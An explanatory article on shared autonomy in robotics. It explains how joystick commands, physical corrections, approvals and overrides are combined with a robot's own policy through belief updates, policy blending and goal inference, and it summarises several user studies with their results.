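# Shared autonomy in robots: how human corrections, preferences and overrides enter the control loop during a task

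## What shared autonomy is and where human input enters

In shared autonomy, a person's input and the robot's own decisions jointly determine what the robot does during a task. It lies between teleoperation, where a person directs every movement through a joystick or similar device, and full autonomy, where the robot works alone. Engineers use it in assistive arms, wheelchairs, surgical robots, semi-autonomous cars and space robots. The older name "shared control" usually means the same thing. The survey *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025) describes three design choices in such a system: the form of the person's input, the robot's own control rule, and the arbitration law, which combines the two or selects one for the robot to execute.

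Suppose a person with weak hands is sitting at a kitchen table and wants a drink, and an assistive robot arm can reach a cup of tea and a glass of water. The person tilts a joystick to the left, and the arm moves towards the cup. A screen shows the grasp the robot proposes, with its fingers around the handle, and the person presses "yes". The arm lifts the cup and carries it at eye level, so the person pushes the robot's forearm down to chest height. The tea is close to the rim, so they say "slower". Once the cup is near enough, they press a stop button and take it, ten centimetres before the end of the robot's planned path.

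The joystick tilt is a command. The push is a correction, an input that changes how the robot carries out a task already under way. "Slower" is also a correction, and it reveals a preference, which is how the person wants the task done. "Yes" is an approval of an action the robot has proposed. The stop is an override, an input meant to halt or replace the action the robot has chosen. These categories overlap in practice. A hard tilt away from the cup could be a command or an override, depending on how the robot's software handles it.

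### One cycle of the control loop

Many times a second, a robot controller repeats a cycle in which it senses, updates what it has stored, chooses an action and acts. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) ran their assistive arm at 50 hertz, or one cycle every 20 milliseconds.

In the sensing step, the robot reads its cameras and joint positions, along with input from the person. *A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) lists many channels for this input, including force sensors at the point of contact and electrodes over the muscles or on the scalp. The software can interpret only what the robot senses in this step, so an arm without a microphone cannot respond to a spoken "slower".

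Next the robot updates what it has stored about the world and the person. The left tilt makes the cup a more likely goal than the glass. The push lowers the stored carrying height, "slower" lowers a speed limit, and "yes" confirms that the handle is where the camera detected it.

The robot then chooses its next action using its policy, the rule that maps its current information to an action. Human input can enter at this point without changing any stored data. The software can mix the joystick command with the policy's velocity output, and it can delay the grasp until the "yes" arrives.

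In the last stage, the motors move. A stop button wired to the motor power takes effect here, whatever the policy's output. A push also takes effect here, since a compliant arm gives way under a hand even if the software doesn't respond to the contact. The person sees or feels the result and responds to it, which is why Losey and colleagues count feedback to the person as a third element of shared control, along with intent detection and arbitration.

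An input's effect depends on the step at which it enters the control loop. A joystick tilt that enters only when the robot chooses its action has no further effect once the stick returns to centre, but if the tilt updates the robot's estimate of the person's goal, the arm keeps heading for the cup after the person lets go. In the arm that Javdani and colleagues built, pushing the stick forward moved the hand forward and also raised the estimated probability that the person wanted an object in that direction. With the stick at rest, the arm kept moving according to those estimates.

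### Hidden goals and the mathematics of belief

The standard mathematics for the update and the choice comes from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for robots. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that gives the probability of landing in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) that scores each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. A good policy earns a high expected total of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

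E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ], where 0 < γ < 1.

At the kitchen table, the state includes the positions of the arm, the cup and the glass, and the actions are small movements. The reward might be positive for a delivered drink and negative for a spill.

An MDP takes for granted that the robot always knows what state it is in. At the table it does not. A camera can find the cup, but no camera shows which drink the person wants, and that want is a hidden state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) deals with this by adding a set of possible observations and a function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* once action *a* has led to state *s*′. The robot now keeps a belief *b*, a probability for every state it might be in, and revises it in every cycle:

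*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

The sum predicts which states the last action probably led to. The factor in front gives more weight to states that explain the new observation well, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the cup example, the calculation needs no prediction step, because moving the arm does not change what the person wants. Suppose the robot starts by giving the tea and the water a 50 per cent chance each, and that a person tilts the stick left 80 per cent of the time if they want the tea and 20 per cent of the time if they want the water. One left tilt raises the probability of tea to 80 per cent, a second raises it to 94, and a right tilt then lowers it back to 80. This calculation treats each tilt as independent evidence, but readings taken 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical. A robot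 that counted each reading in full would put the probability above 99 per cent within a tenth of a second, from a single hand movement.

A robot can also learn from not seeing something. In one of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, where one is the goal and the other three look alike. Each move goes in the intended direction nine times in ten. The robot starts with equal belief in the three plain squares. As it moves east twice without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square rises from 33 per cent to 45 and then to 74. The designer decides whether a person's lack of input should count in the same way. In Javdani and colleagues' system, the goal probabilities did not change while the joystick was at rest.

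Kaelbling and colleagues also argue that acting on the single most probable state is not good enough in general, because a robot that is unsure may do better to find out more. An arm that gives the tea a probability of 55 per cent could stop and ask. Asking takes a few seconds, and a robot using a POMDP weighs that delay against the value of the answer, as it would weigh any other action. For robots that learn from experience, it also matters that a correctly computed belief holds everything that past actions and observations reveal about the present state. A robot that maintains such a belief need not keep a record of those actions and observations, while one without an explicit belief needs some other way to use the past.

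Javdani and colleagues applied this model with the person's goal as the only hidden quantity. Carrying height and speed are part of the reward rather than the goal, so a robot can be certain that the person wants the tea and still carry it too high.

### What a single push can change

A person pushes on a robot's forearm for half a second, and the arm drops. The robot's software determines what the arm does after the person lets go.

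If the controller only yields to force, the arm rises back to its planned path unless the person keeps pushing. If the push causes a state update, the robot changes an estimate or setting, here the carrying height, and the arm stays low for the rest of the delivery. The robot can also record the push as a label by saving the camera image and joint positions from that moment with the motion the person imposed. Someone later retrains the policy on this example. Recording the label doesn't change the current delivery, but after retraining the arm may carry every cup lower, possibly for other people as well. A robot can use the same push as both a state update and a label.

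Hagenow and colleagues describe systems that use human input only during the current task and systems that learn from it for future tasks. In Inference-Time Policy Steering, a person nudges the arm or sketches a path, and this input biases the motions that the policy generates. The policy's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing for next time. In other work, the person interrupts the robot and guides it by hand so that it behaves better in future instances of the task. Spoken corrections in a system by Zha and colleagues help in the moment and are also incorporated into the policy, which reduces later interventions.

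The two uses also go wrong in different ways. Suppose someone's elbow bumps the arm by accident. If the robot uses the push to update its state, the cup travels too low, and the person sees it and corrects it with one push upward. If the robot stores the push as a training label, the mistake joins thousands of other labels, and its effect may appear weeks later, when nobody can trace the source. But a robot that keeps no labels may need the same push at every meal. A saved setting, such as a note that this person likes the cup low, falls between a state update and a label because it outlasts the task but involves no retraining.

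### History

Raymond Goertz built the first modern remote manipulators in the 1940s and 1950s so that people could handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016). Operators controlled the earliest ones with arrays of on–off switches. Goertz then linked pairs of arms mechanically, so that the far arm copied the near one and the operator, who still made every decision, could feel forces through the linkage.

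Space flight made that arrangement hard to keep, because radio signals take time to travel and an operator who sees each movement late has to move, wait and look again. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer that could make limited decisions under supervision from home base. This approach became supervisory control. Sheridan later wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the person sends goals, constraints, suggestions and orders, and the machine reports its progress and difficulties. Sheridan added that the scheme helps even without a delay, since a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when a grasped object starts to slip.

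Hagenow and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and to work on an "autonomous control subsystem" at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Freedy, Hull and colleagues (1971) describe a subsystem of that name in *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control*. At first it passively observed while the operator did all the work, and it built a decision policy from the conditional probabilities of the operator's actions in each situation. It gradually took over until the operator was left as an "action initiator and inhibitor". In a pilot experiment, it took over most of the decisions after fairly short training and guided a manipulator through a series of tasks. The operator's movements thus served as both control signals and training data, and the operator's remaining role looks much like approval and override, so one machine already combined several ideas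 that now compete.

"Shared autonomy" entered the robotics literature nearly twenty years later. Among its earliest uses was ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the space shuttle Columbia in 1993. Before the flight, Hirzinger, Heindl and colleagues (1992) wrote in *Multisensory shared autonomy* that shared autonomy was based on local sensory feedback. The gripper carried force sensors, touch sensors, nine laser range finders and a tiny pair of stereo cameras, according to *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, an account by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Signals took five to seven seconds to travel up and back, too long for anyone on the ground to correct a contact as it happened. This delay largely determined how the work was divided. Operators steered using computer graphics that predicted the arm's motion, and the robot used its sensors to refine the path on board. In its various modes of operation,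 the robot assembled a truss, disconnected and reconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a free-floating object. At the kitchen table there is no such delay, so the person can step in at any control cycle, and the designer has to decide each time how the robot should interpret the intervention.

Space has since become a small part of the field. Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics venues for the years 2020 to 2024 and kept 195 papers. Of these, 49 concern assistive robots, 46 general manipulation and only 8 space. They also counted how people gave their input, and some papers fall into more than one category.

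| Input method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Direct control, such as joysticks and keyboards | 54 |
| Haptic devices | 44 |
| Kinesthetic control | 30 |
| Physiological signals, such as muscle activity | 23 |
| Gestures and hand tracking | 18 |
| Graphical interfaces | 14 |
| Virtual or augmented reality | 9 |
| Language | 4 |
| Implicit cues | 2 |

Six more papers used simulations or datasets, or had no real interaction. All four language papers date from 2023 and 2024, so speech is probably more common now than the table shows. Robot policies that take verbal instructions have spread since then. *SAPS* (2026) blends teleoperation with one such policy, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions.

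The same survey groups the papers by their main benefit to the person. In 111 of them, the robot improves the quality of the input, for example by turning a shaky joystick tilt into a clean approach to the handle. Another 43 reduce the amount of input needed, for instance by letting a two-axis joystick control an arm with many joints. In 31, the robot saves the person time by working alone and requesting help with the grasp. In the remaining 10, one person divides their effort among several robots.

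### Shared control or shared autonomy

Some authors do distinguish shared control from shared autonomy. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, separate them by who adjusts the robot's level of autonomy. In shared control the person sets it, usually for the whole task, and in shared autonomy the robot adjusts it from what it infers about the person and the surroundings. The kitchen arm with a dial for "more help" would be shared control, but it would become shared autonomy if it helped more as it became more certain about the tea. Niemeyer and colleagues use "shared control" for everything between direct and supervisory control. Javdani and colleagues extend "shared autonomy" to teams in which the person and the robot act separately on related goals, such as wrapping and stamping different boxes.

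Selvaggio and colleagues' distinction is real, but it is hard to apply to an arm that has a dial and also adapts by itself. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review that covers assistive technology, treats the two terms as synonyms. Hagenow and colleagues also use them interchangeably, and point out that early work from the ROTEX group did too. "Mixed-initiative control" is a narrower term, meaning that either side may start, interrupt or hand over action, as the kitchen arm does when it stops to propose a grasp.

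### Five views of human input

The deeper disagreement concerns what an input is to the robot that receives it. Researchers have built systems on five different answers.

- An input is a share of the motion command, which the robot combines with the movement it has computed for itself.
- An input is evidence of what the person wants, from which the robot infers the goal of the task and the manner of doing it.
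- An input is training data, and its main value lies in the better policy that a later round of learning can draw from it.
- An input is context, which the policy reads along with the rest of the interaction history and answers in its next action, without retraining.
- An input is an order, which the robot carries out even when its own estimate of the person's goal points the other way.

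## Input as a share of the motion command

The simplest method treats a joystick tilt as a velocity and mixes it with the robot's own velocity. The calculation is the same whatever the person's reason for tilting the stick.

Mixing two commands takes only a few multiplications and additions, so the person's input can take effect in the cycle in which it arrives. This speed matters more now that the robot's part of the command often comes from a large neural network. In the hardware tests of *SAPS*, the VLA model computed a new plan twice a second, while the software mixed in the person's input fifteen times a second, so the person could redirect the arm several times between plans.

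Blending also works without inferring the person's goal, so it doesn't need a list of possible goals. Robots that infer goals usually start from such a list, and someone who wants an object that isn't on it gets poor help or none. Because blending works on the final action, it doesn't require access to the inside of the robot's policy, and a designer can add it to an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining.

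Finally, the person directly influences the robot's motion, so they can see what their input does and adjust it without knowing how the software works.

### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave the mixture its standard form, which they call policy blending:

executed action = α × robot action + (1 − α) × human action, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

At α = 0 the person teleoperates the arm, and at α = 1 the robot works alone. Suppose the joystick commands 10 centimetres a second to the left, and the robot's plan calls for 6 to the left and 8 forward. With α at 0.5, the arm moves 8 to the left and 4 forward.

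If the robot's command is the right one, blending reduces the effect of the person's errors. A tremor that would push the arm off course at 4 centimetres a second pushes it at only 1 when α is 0.75. Blending also weakens a deliberate change of course in the same proportion, so a good rule for α has to suppress the tremor while letting the deliberate change through.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many older forms of assistance are special cases of this formula that differ in α and in what the robot contributes.

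| Method | Robot action | α |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the person | The robot's own plan | 0 while the person gives input, otherwise 1 |
| Takeover by the robot | A plan for the final grasp | 0 at first, 1 once the hand is near the object |
| Fixed blending | The robot's own plan | A constant, such as 0.5 |
| Potential field | A push away from obstacles | A constant |
| Virtual fixture | The part of the person's motion that follows a set path | The stiffness of the guide |

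A virtual fixture is a software limit that guides motion, much as a ruler guides a pencil. It leaves the person's commanded motion along the path unchanged and multiplies commanded motion away from the path by (1 − α). At α = 1 the tool cannot leave the path, and at α = 0.8 it moves away at a fifth of the speed the person commands in that direction.

Two opposed commands can cancel and leave the robot standing still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can almost always get it moving again by giving a different input. This fails in only two cases. In the first, the robot responds to every possible input with a command in exactly the opposite direction, at *k* times the input's speed, with α equal to 1/(*k* + 1). In the second, the robot commands no motion and keeps α at 1.

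They also tested how large α should be. Eight students controlled a robot by moving their own bodies and reached for the farther of two objects. In both modes, α rose as the student's arm pose came closer to the object the robot had predicted. In the timid mode it levelled off below full control, while in the aggressive mode the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and 30 seconds longer when the robot predicted the wrong object than when it predicted the right one. Wrong predictions did more harm in the aggressive mode, but on hard tasks with a correct prediction that mode was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, students disagreed about which mode was better, and some accepted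 a slightly slower arm because they felt more in control of it.

The 16 per cent comes from eight people and one robot, so the exact figure won't carry over to other systems, but the dependence on whether the robot is right probably will. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), by the same two researchers, concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

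### Letting agreement set α

*SAPS* does without any estimate of confidence and looks only at whether the two commands agree. If θ is the angle between the person's command and the model's, then

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)).

Each command has six components, three for moving the robot's hand and three for turning it, and the cosine covers all six together.

| Angle between the commands | α (robot's share) | Person's share |
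|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 45° | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 135° | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| 180° (opposed) | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The person gets the larger share only when their input points more than 90 degrees away from the model's command. If the model commands straight ahead and the person pushes at 45 degrees with the same speed, the arm's direction changes by less than one degree. A gentle steering correction therefore has little effect, and the person has to push back against the robot to gain control. The cosine also doesn't depend on speed. Someone who pushes in the robot's direction but more slowly, hoping to slow it down, supplies 0.2 per cent of the command, and the arm keeps its speed.

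*SAPS* compares this cosine rule with two simpler ones. Any input above a tiny threshold sets α to 0 under takeover and to 0.5 under equal blending. All three rules return full control to the model when the stick is at rest. The formula doesn't apply to the gripper, because averaging "open" and "closed" wouldn't produce a grip that can hold a cup. Instead, the person toggles the gripper, and on hardware the model cannot reverse that choice for five seconds.

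Fourteen able-bodied people aged 18 to 37 tried plain teleoperation and the three rules with a pretrained VLA model called π0.5. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects into drawers. With a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup. They did each task three times with each method and did not know which method was active. One participant missed the real-arm tasks because of a setup problem.

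| | Robot alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation (14 people)** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Time with human input | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| Workload (0–100) | – | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| **Hardware (13 people)** | | | | | |
| Success | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Time with human input | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
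| Workload (0–100) | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On hardware, the model and the person each failed most of the time alone. With takeover they succeeded in 77.4 per cent of attempts, although the person gave input for less than half the time. This is probably because the model had the fine motor skill but kept reaching situations unlike its training data, and the person could move the arm back to situations the data covered. A separate test with expert users supports this. When the target object lay 15 centimetres or more from its usual place, the success rate of the model alone fell to 22.9 per cent, while the rates with equal blending and the cosine rule stayed above 93 per cent.

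Participants' preferences differed between simulation and hardware. In simulation, 7 of 14 ranked the cosine rule first and 6 chose takeover. On hardware, 6 of 13 ranked takeover first, 4 chose equal blending, 3 chose the cosine rule and none chose teleoperation. The statistical tests compare each rule only with teleoperation, so the study is good evidence for sharing control on these tasks but weak evidence about which rule is best.

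Equal blending did no better than teleoperation in simulation because one of the two tasks needed a long movement directly against the model's command. If the person commands full speed and the model commands 60 per cent of full speed in the opposite direction, fixing α at 0.5 moves the arm forward at a fifth of full speed, and each attempt ended after 30 seconds. If the model also commands full speed, the arm stops. A sideways push would free it, as Dragan and Srinivasa proved, but would not take it where the task required. In the same situation, the cosine rule gives the person 99.8 per cent of the command, and takeover gives the person all of it.

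One further participant, a 40-year-old with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots, had a different result. On hardware, this user succeeded as often with shared control as with teleoperation and finished 15.5 per cent faster, but ranked teleoperation first. The user also reported a lower workload for teleoperation, at 27.5 compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three blending rules. Blending seems to help most when direct control is hard, and this user did not find it very hard.

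### When two safe commands average into a collision

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, objects that the average of two good plans can be a bad one. For example, a robot is at (0, 0) and a pillar is at (1, 0), where the first number is the distance ahead and the second is the distance to the left. The person steers left, through (1, 1), while the robot's plan goes right, through (1, −1). Both routes are safe, but their average goes through (1, 0), the centre of the pillar.

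Changing the weights does not help much. If the pillar reaches half a unit to each side, every α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. The robot overrules a person whose route was safe when α is well above that range, and gives almost no assistance when α is well below it.

Trautman attributes the problem to the robot reducing its options to a single best plan before it took the person's input into account, even though it could also have passed on the left. Trautman proved that linear blending, the weighted average in the formula above, is the best possible combination when the person and the robot each have only one plausible route. When either has several, it is generally not the best.

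The cosine rule is initially no better than equal blending here. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so α is 0.5 and the robot heads for the pillar. It can recover if the person and the model each keep aiming for their own gap. A fifth of the way to the pillar, the two directions are 103 degrees apart and α has dropped to 0.21, so the robot turns towards the person's side, whereas with α fixed at 0.5 it would continue straight ahead. *SAPS* acknowledges that both rules can run objects into obstacles when the person and the model choose different sides, and adds that users of the cosine rule can back the arm out by pushing against its direction of travel.

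Trautman's alternative, probabilistic shared control, keeps every route open until the person's input has counted. It scores each pair of routes, one for the person and one for the robot, by multiplying three numbers: the probability of the person's route, the probability of the robot's route, and an agreement factor that falls as the routes move apart,

exp(−(distance between the routes)² / 2γ).

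The robot then executes its half of the best pair. Suppose its planner gives the right-hand route a probability of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, the person is clearly steering left, and γ is 1. The right-hand route is 2 units from the person's, so it scores 0.6 × e⁻², or about 0.08. The left-hand route scores 0.4, so the robot goes left. Driving straight ahead scores almost nothing because the planner gives almost no probability to routes through obstacles. If the planner has only one route, with variance σ², the method reduces to ordinary blending with α = γ/(γ + σ²), so the person has more influence when the robot's plan has more room for variation.

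A second complaint is about systems such as Dragan and Srinivasa's, which use the person's movements to predict a goal and then average the resulting plan with those same movements. Trautman argues that this counts the same evidence twice, and sees no principled way to adjust the weights to compensate.

Designers' most obvious reply is to add a collision guard that discards unsafe commands. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman describes a case where this fails. A robot is in a hallway where a crowd is waiting for a lift. The operator hears the lift coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The guard detects people in the way and discards the command, and the robot ends up stuck between the crowd and the lift. The example shows a drawback of guards, but it is a thought experiment, and most operators would probably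 accept that drawback to keep a robot from driving into people on a mistaken command.

Takeover avoids the pillar problem because it never averages the human's and robot's commands. Trautman's counterexample is a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A car that hands over full control will follow that steering input. Whether a person should have that authority is a separate dispute from how to mix two commands.

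Another solution is to pick one of the two commands at random, choosing the robot's with probability α. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) points out that randomness avoids the odd results of blending "up" with "down". At the pillar, the robot would go left half the time and right half the time. It would have to keep to its choice for a while, though, because drawing a new command fifty times a second would average out to the straight line again.

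Trautman's 2015 argument came without experiments, but Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later tested it in a wheelchair simulator with narrow corridors and a doorway (*Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, 2017). They analysed data from ten able-bodied people, who drove with a joystick, a set of head switches and a switch worked by sipping and puffing air. With the sip-and-puff switch, the average number of collisions was 29.0 without help, 9.4 with linear blending and 5.4 with probabilistic shared control. With the head switches, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2, in the same order. Both methods significantly reduced collisions on these two interfaces, and overall they performed about equally well. Neither made a significant difference with the joystick, which people could already use well.

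The linear blender in this experiment raised α towards 1 as the wheelchair came close to an obstacle, so the planner had nearly full control where averaging would have been dangerous. Trautman's objection holds against any rule that keeps α at an intermediate value while the person and the planner have chosen different routes. It is much weaker against a rule that reliably moves α away from intermediate values in time, although such a rule sometimes overrules a person who was right.

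### Adding corrections to a plan

Averaging makes little sense when the robot's plan is nearly right and the person wants to change one detail. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, replaced the average with a sum:

executed state = planned state + the person's offset.

With no input, the offset is zero and the robot follows its plan in full. The offset behaves like a damped spring, growing smoothly to a set limit while the person pushes and shrinking back to zero after they let go. It can apply to quantities other than position, such as how hard a tool presses on a surface. Pushing against the direction of travel slows the robot and can make it back up to redo a spot it missed. The correction leaves the plan itself unchanged, as does a push on an arm that only yields to force.

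Six people tried the method on three tasks modelled on aircraft manufacturing. The researchers built faults into the robot's plan: rivets 3 millimetres out of line, too little force on a stain that needed polishing, and a misaligned roller pass that would crease a vinyl sheet. Participants also did the tasks by hand, and with a shared control method in which they steered the tool's position and the robot controlled its orientation.

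| Task | Measure | By hand | Steering the position | Correcting the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivets | Input time | 7.9 s | 34.9 s | 9.8 s |
| | Total time | 8.5 s | 64.0 s | 44.3 s |
| Polishing | Input time | 7.7 s | 21.5 s | 6.3 s |
| | Total time | 7.7 s | 24.1 s | 12.3 s |
| Vinyl sheet | Input time | 45.9 s | 46.5 s | 14.7 s |
| | Total time | 47.2 s | 82.7 s | 118.6 s |

Correcting the plan needed less input than steering in all three tasks, and quality in the polishing and vinyl tasks was similar across methods. The vinyl task took longest with plan correction, partly because the researchers ran the robot slowly so that people could spot problems. The study had six participants and used faults planted in advance, so it shows that the method can work but provides little evidence of how often it would be worth using in a real factory.

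The method relies on a good plan and on a person who knows what the plan is. It also has the pillar problem, so offsets suit small errors better than changes of route. If the planned route passes the pillar through the point (1, −1), an offset of one unit to the left puts the robot into the pillar, and only an offset of two units reaches the other route.

### Setting α from confidence and intent

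Recent rules for α use more than the angle between the two commands. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system mainly for collecting training data, sets α from the agreement between the commands, the policy's uncertainty and the strength of the person's push. It measures uncertainty by how far the current observation lies from the policy's training data. If the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, in full agreement with a fully confident policy, the robot's share settles at about 0.91. If the person pushes at full strength, they get almost all the control, even when the commands agree. This fixes a problem with the cosine rule, under which someone who pushes hard in the same direction as the policy gets no response. The rule also sets α separately for horizontal motion, vertical motion and rotation, so a person can lower the cup without taking over the rest of the movement.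 Transfers of control between person and policy were 57 per cent smoother than with full takeover.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, set α from the robot's belief about what the person wants, which it infers from their gaze and joystick movements. This gives up some of the simplicity of blending, since the share of control now depends on a theory of the person's goal. Model predictive control means that the robot repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion by minimising a cost. Here, leaving out rotation, the cost at each planned step is

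*H* × (distance to where the person is steering)² + (1 − *H*) × Σ *b*(*g*) × (distance to object *g*)².

*b*(*g*) is the probability that the person wants object *g*. *H* is the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty scaled from 0, when one object is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. The controller also stays within limits on speed and distance from obstacles. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classes such methods as indirect blending, because the mixture results from solving an optimisation problem.

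When no limit is active, the lowest-cost position is still the familiar weighted average of where the person is steering and the probability-weighted centre of the objects, with α equal to 1 − *H*. With six objects, 90 per cent confidence in one and the rest spread evenly, α is about 0.73. If two objects are equally likely and the other four are ruled out, α is still about 0.61, and the robot's share pulls the hand towards the empty space between the two. The obstacle limits prevent collisions but do not make the robot choose one object, so Trautman's objection about routes applies to objects here.

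In the experiment, such ties did not last long enough to do much harm. Twenty people used a game controller to pick three items in a set order from a container, and the robot reached 90 per cent confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. The researchers compared their method with two other predictive controllers, one that weights possible targets by distance and one that is given the target in advance and shifts control to the robot as the hand nears it.

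| | Intent-informed | Known target, by proximity | Distance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| "I felt I was in control" (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The experiment had no plain teleoperation condition, and Genua and colleagues have not yet separated the contribution of gaze from that of the joystick. People felt about as much in control with the intent-informed method as with the proximity method, although they supplied only 40 per cent as much input. They had to supply the most input with the distance-weighted controller, yet felt least in control with it and often described its behaviour as abrupt and unintuitive.

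## Input as evidence of the person's goal

A joystick tilt is evidence of the person's goal, so it should change the robot's estimate of that goal as well as the motion of the arm. A blending rule instead uses the tilt once and then discards it.

The hand of an assistive arm can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, but a typical joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the person presses a button to switch between modes. A robot that has inferred the goal can make the movements that the joystick isn't currently controlling, such as turning the hand to face a handle.

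Many systems use the information to predict a single goal, then help once their confidence in it passes a threshold. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, argued that singling out one goal in a cluttered scene can be difficult or even impossible, so a robot that waits for certainty may help only at the end. They proposed that the robot should help with every plausible goal from the start, in proportion to how likely each one is.

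### From a tilt to a belief

To treat a tilt as evidence, the robot needs a model of how people steer. The usual model assumes that people are noisily rational: they tend to choose inputs that reach their goal at low cost, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If *C*ᵍ(ξ) is the cost of a sequence of inputs ξ for someone with goal *g*, then

p(ξ | *g*) ∝ exp(−*C*ᵍ(ξ)).

For a single input *u* in state *x*, Javdani and colleagues use the approximation

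p(*u* | *x*, *g*) = exp(*V*ᵍ(*x*) − *Q*ᵍ(*x*, *u*)).

Here *V*ᵍ is the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from *x*, and *Q*ᵍ is the cost if the person first gives input *u* and then steers perfectly. The difference is the extra cost caused by the input. The best input for reaching the tea scores 1, an input with one unit of extra cost scores 0.37, and one with three units scores 0.05.

Bayes' rule then turns these scores into a belief:

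*b*(*g*) = p(*g*) · Πₜ p(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *g*) / Σ (the same product for every possible goal).

The researchers set the costs with a simple rule written by hand. Each moment has a fixed cost while the hand is far from an object, and a lower cost as the hand gets closer. This fits their observation that people covered the distance at a steady speed and slowed down to line up the grasp. Most objects allow several grasps, so the robot plans its help using the lowest cost among them.

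The robot must infer the person's goal from their inputs, not from the arm's path. Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent probability that the person wants the tea and moves the arm towards the cup. If it then counted that movement as evidence of the person's goal, its estimate would rise, it would help more, and its estimate would rise again. Prediction methods that use only the arm's starting and current positions are vulnerable to this feedback loop.

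### Acting before the goal is certain

Solving Javdani and colleagues' POMDP exactly is infeasible for continuous motion, so they used an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP. For each possible goal, the robot works out the remaining cost of an action as if it knew that goal. It averages these costs using its belief and picks the action with the lowest average:

*Q*(*b*, *u*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*g*) · *Q*ᵍ(*x*, *u*, *a*).

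This amounts to assuming that the goal will come to light immediately after the action.

Suppose there are two possible goals, A and B, and the robot can move towards either or go straight ahead.

| Action | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B | Average at *b*(A) = 0.5 | Average at 0.8 | Average at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | **3.2** | 4.2 |
| Towards B | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
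| Forward | 4 | 4 | **4.0** | 4.0 | **4.0** |

The robot switches from going forward to heading for A when its belief that the person wants A reaches two-thirds. With no evidence either way, the belief is 0.5 and the robot goes forward. Then the person gives an input that has a probability of 0.8 if they want A and 0.2 if they want B. The belief in A rises to 0.8, and the robot heads for A. A later input has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the belief to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and the robot goes forward again. A predict-then-act system with a threshold of 90 per cent would have given no help at any of these three moments.

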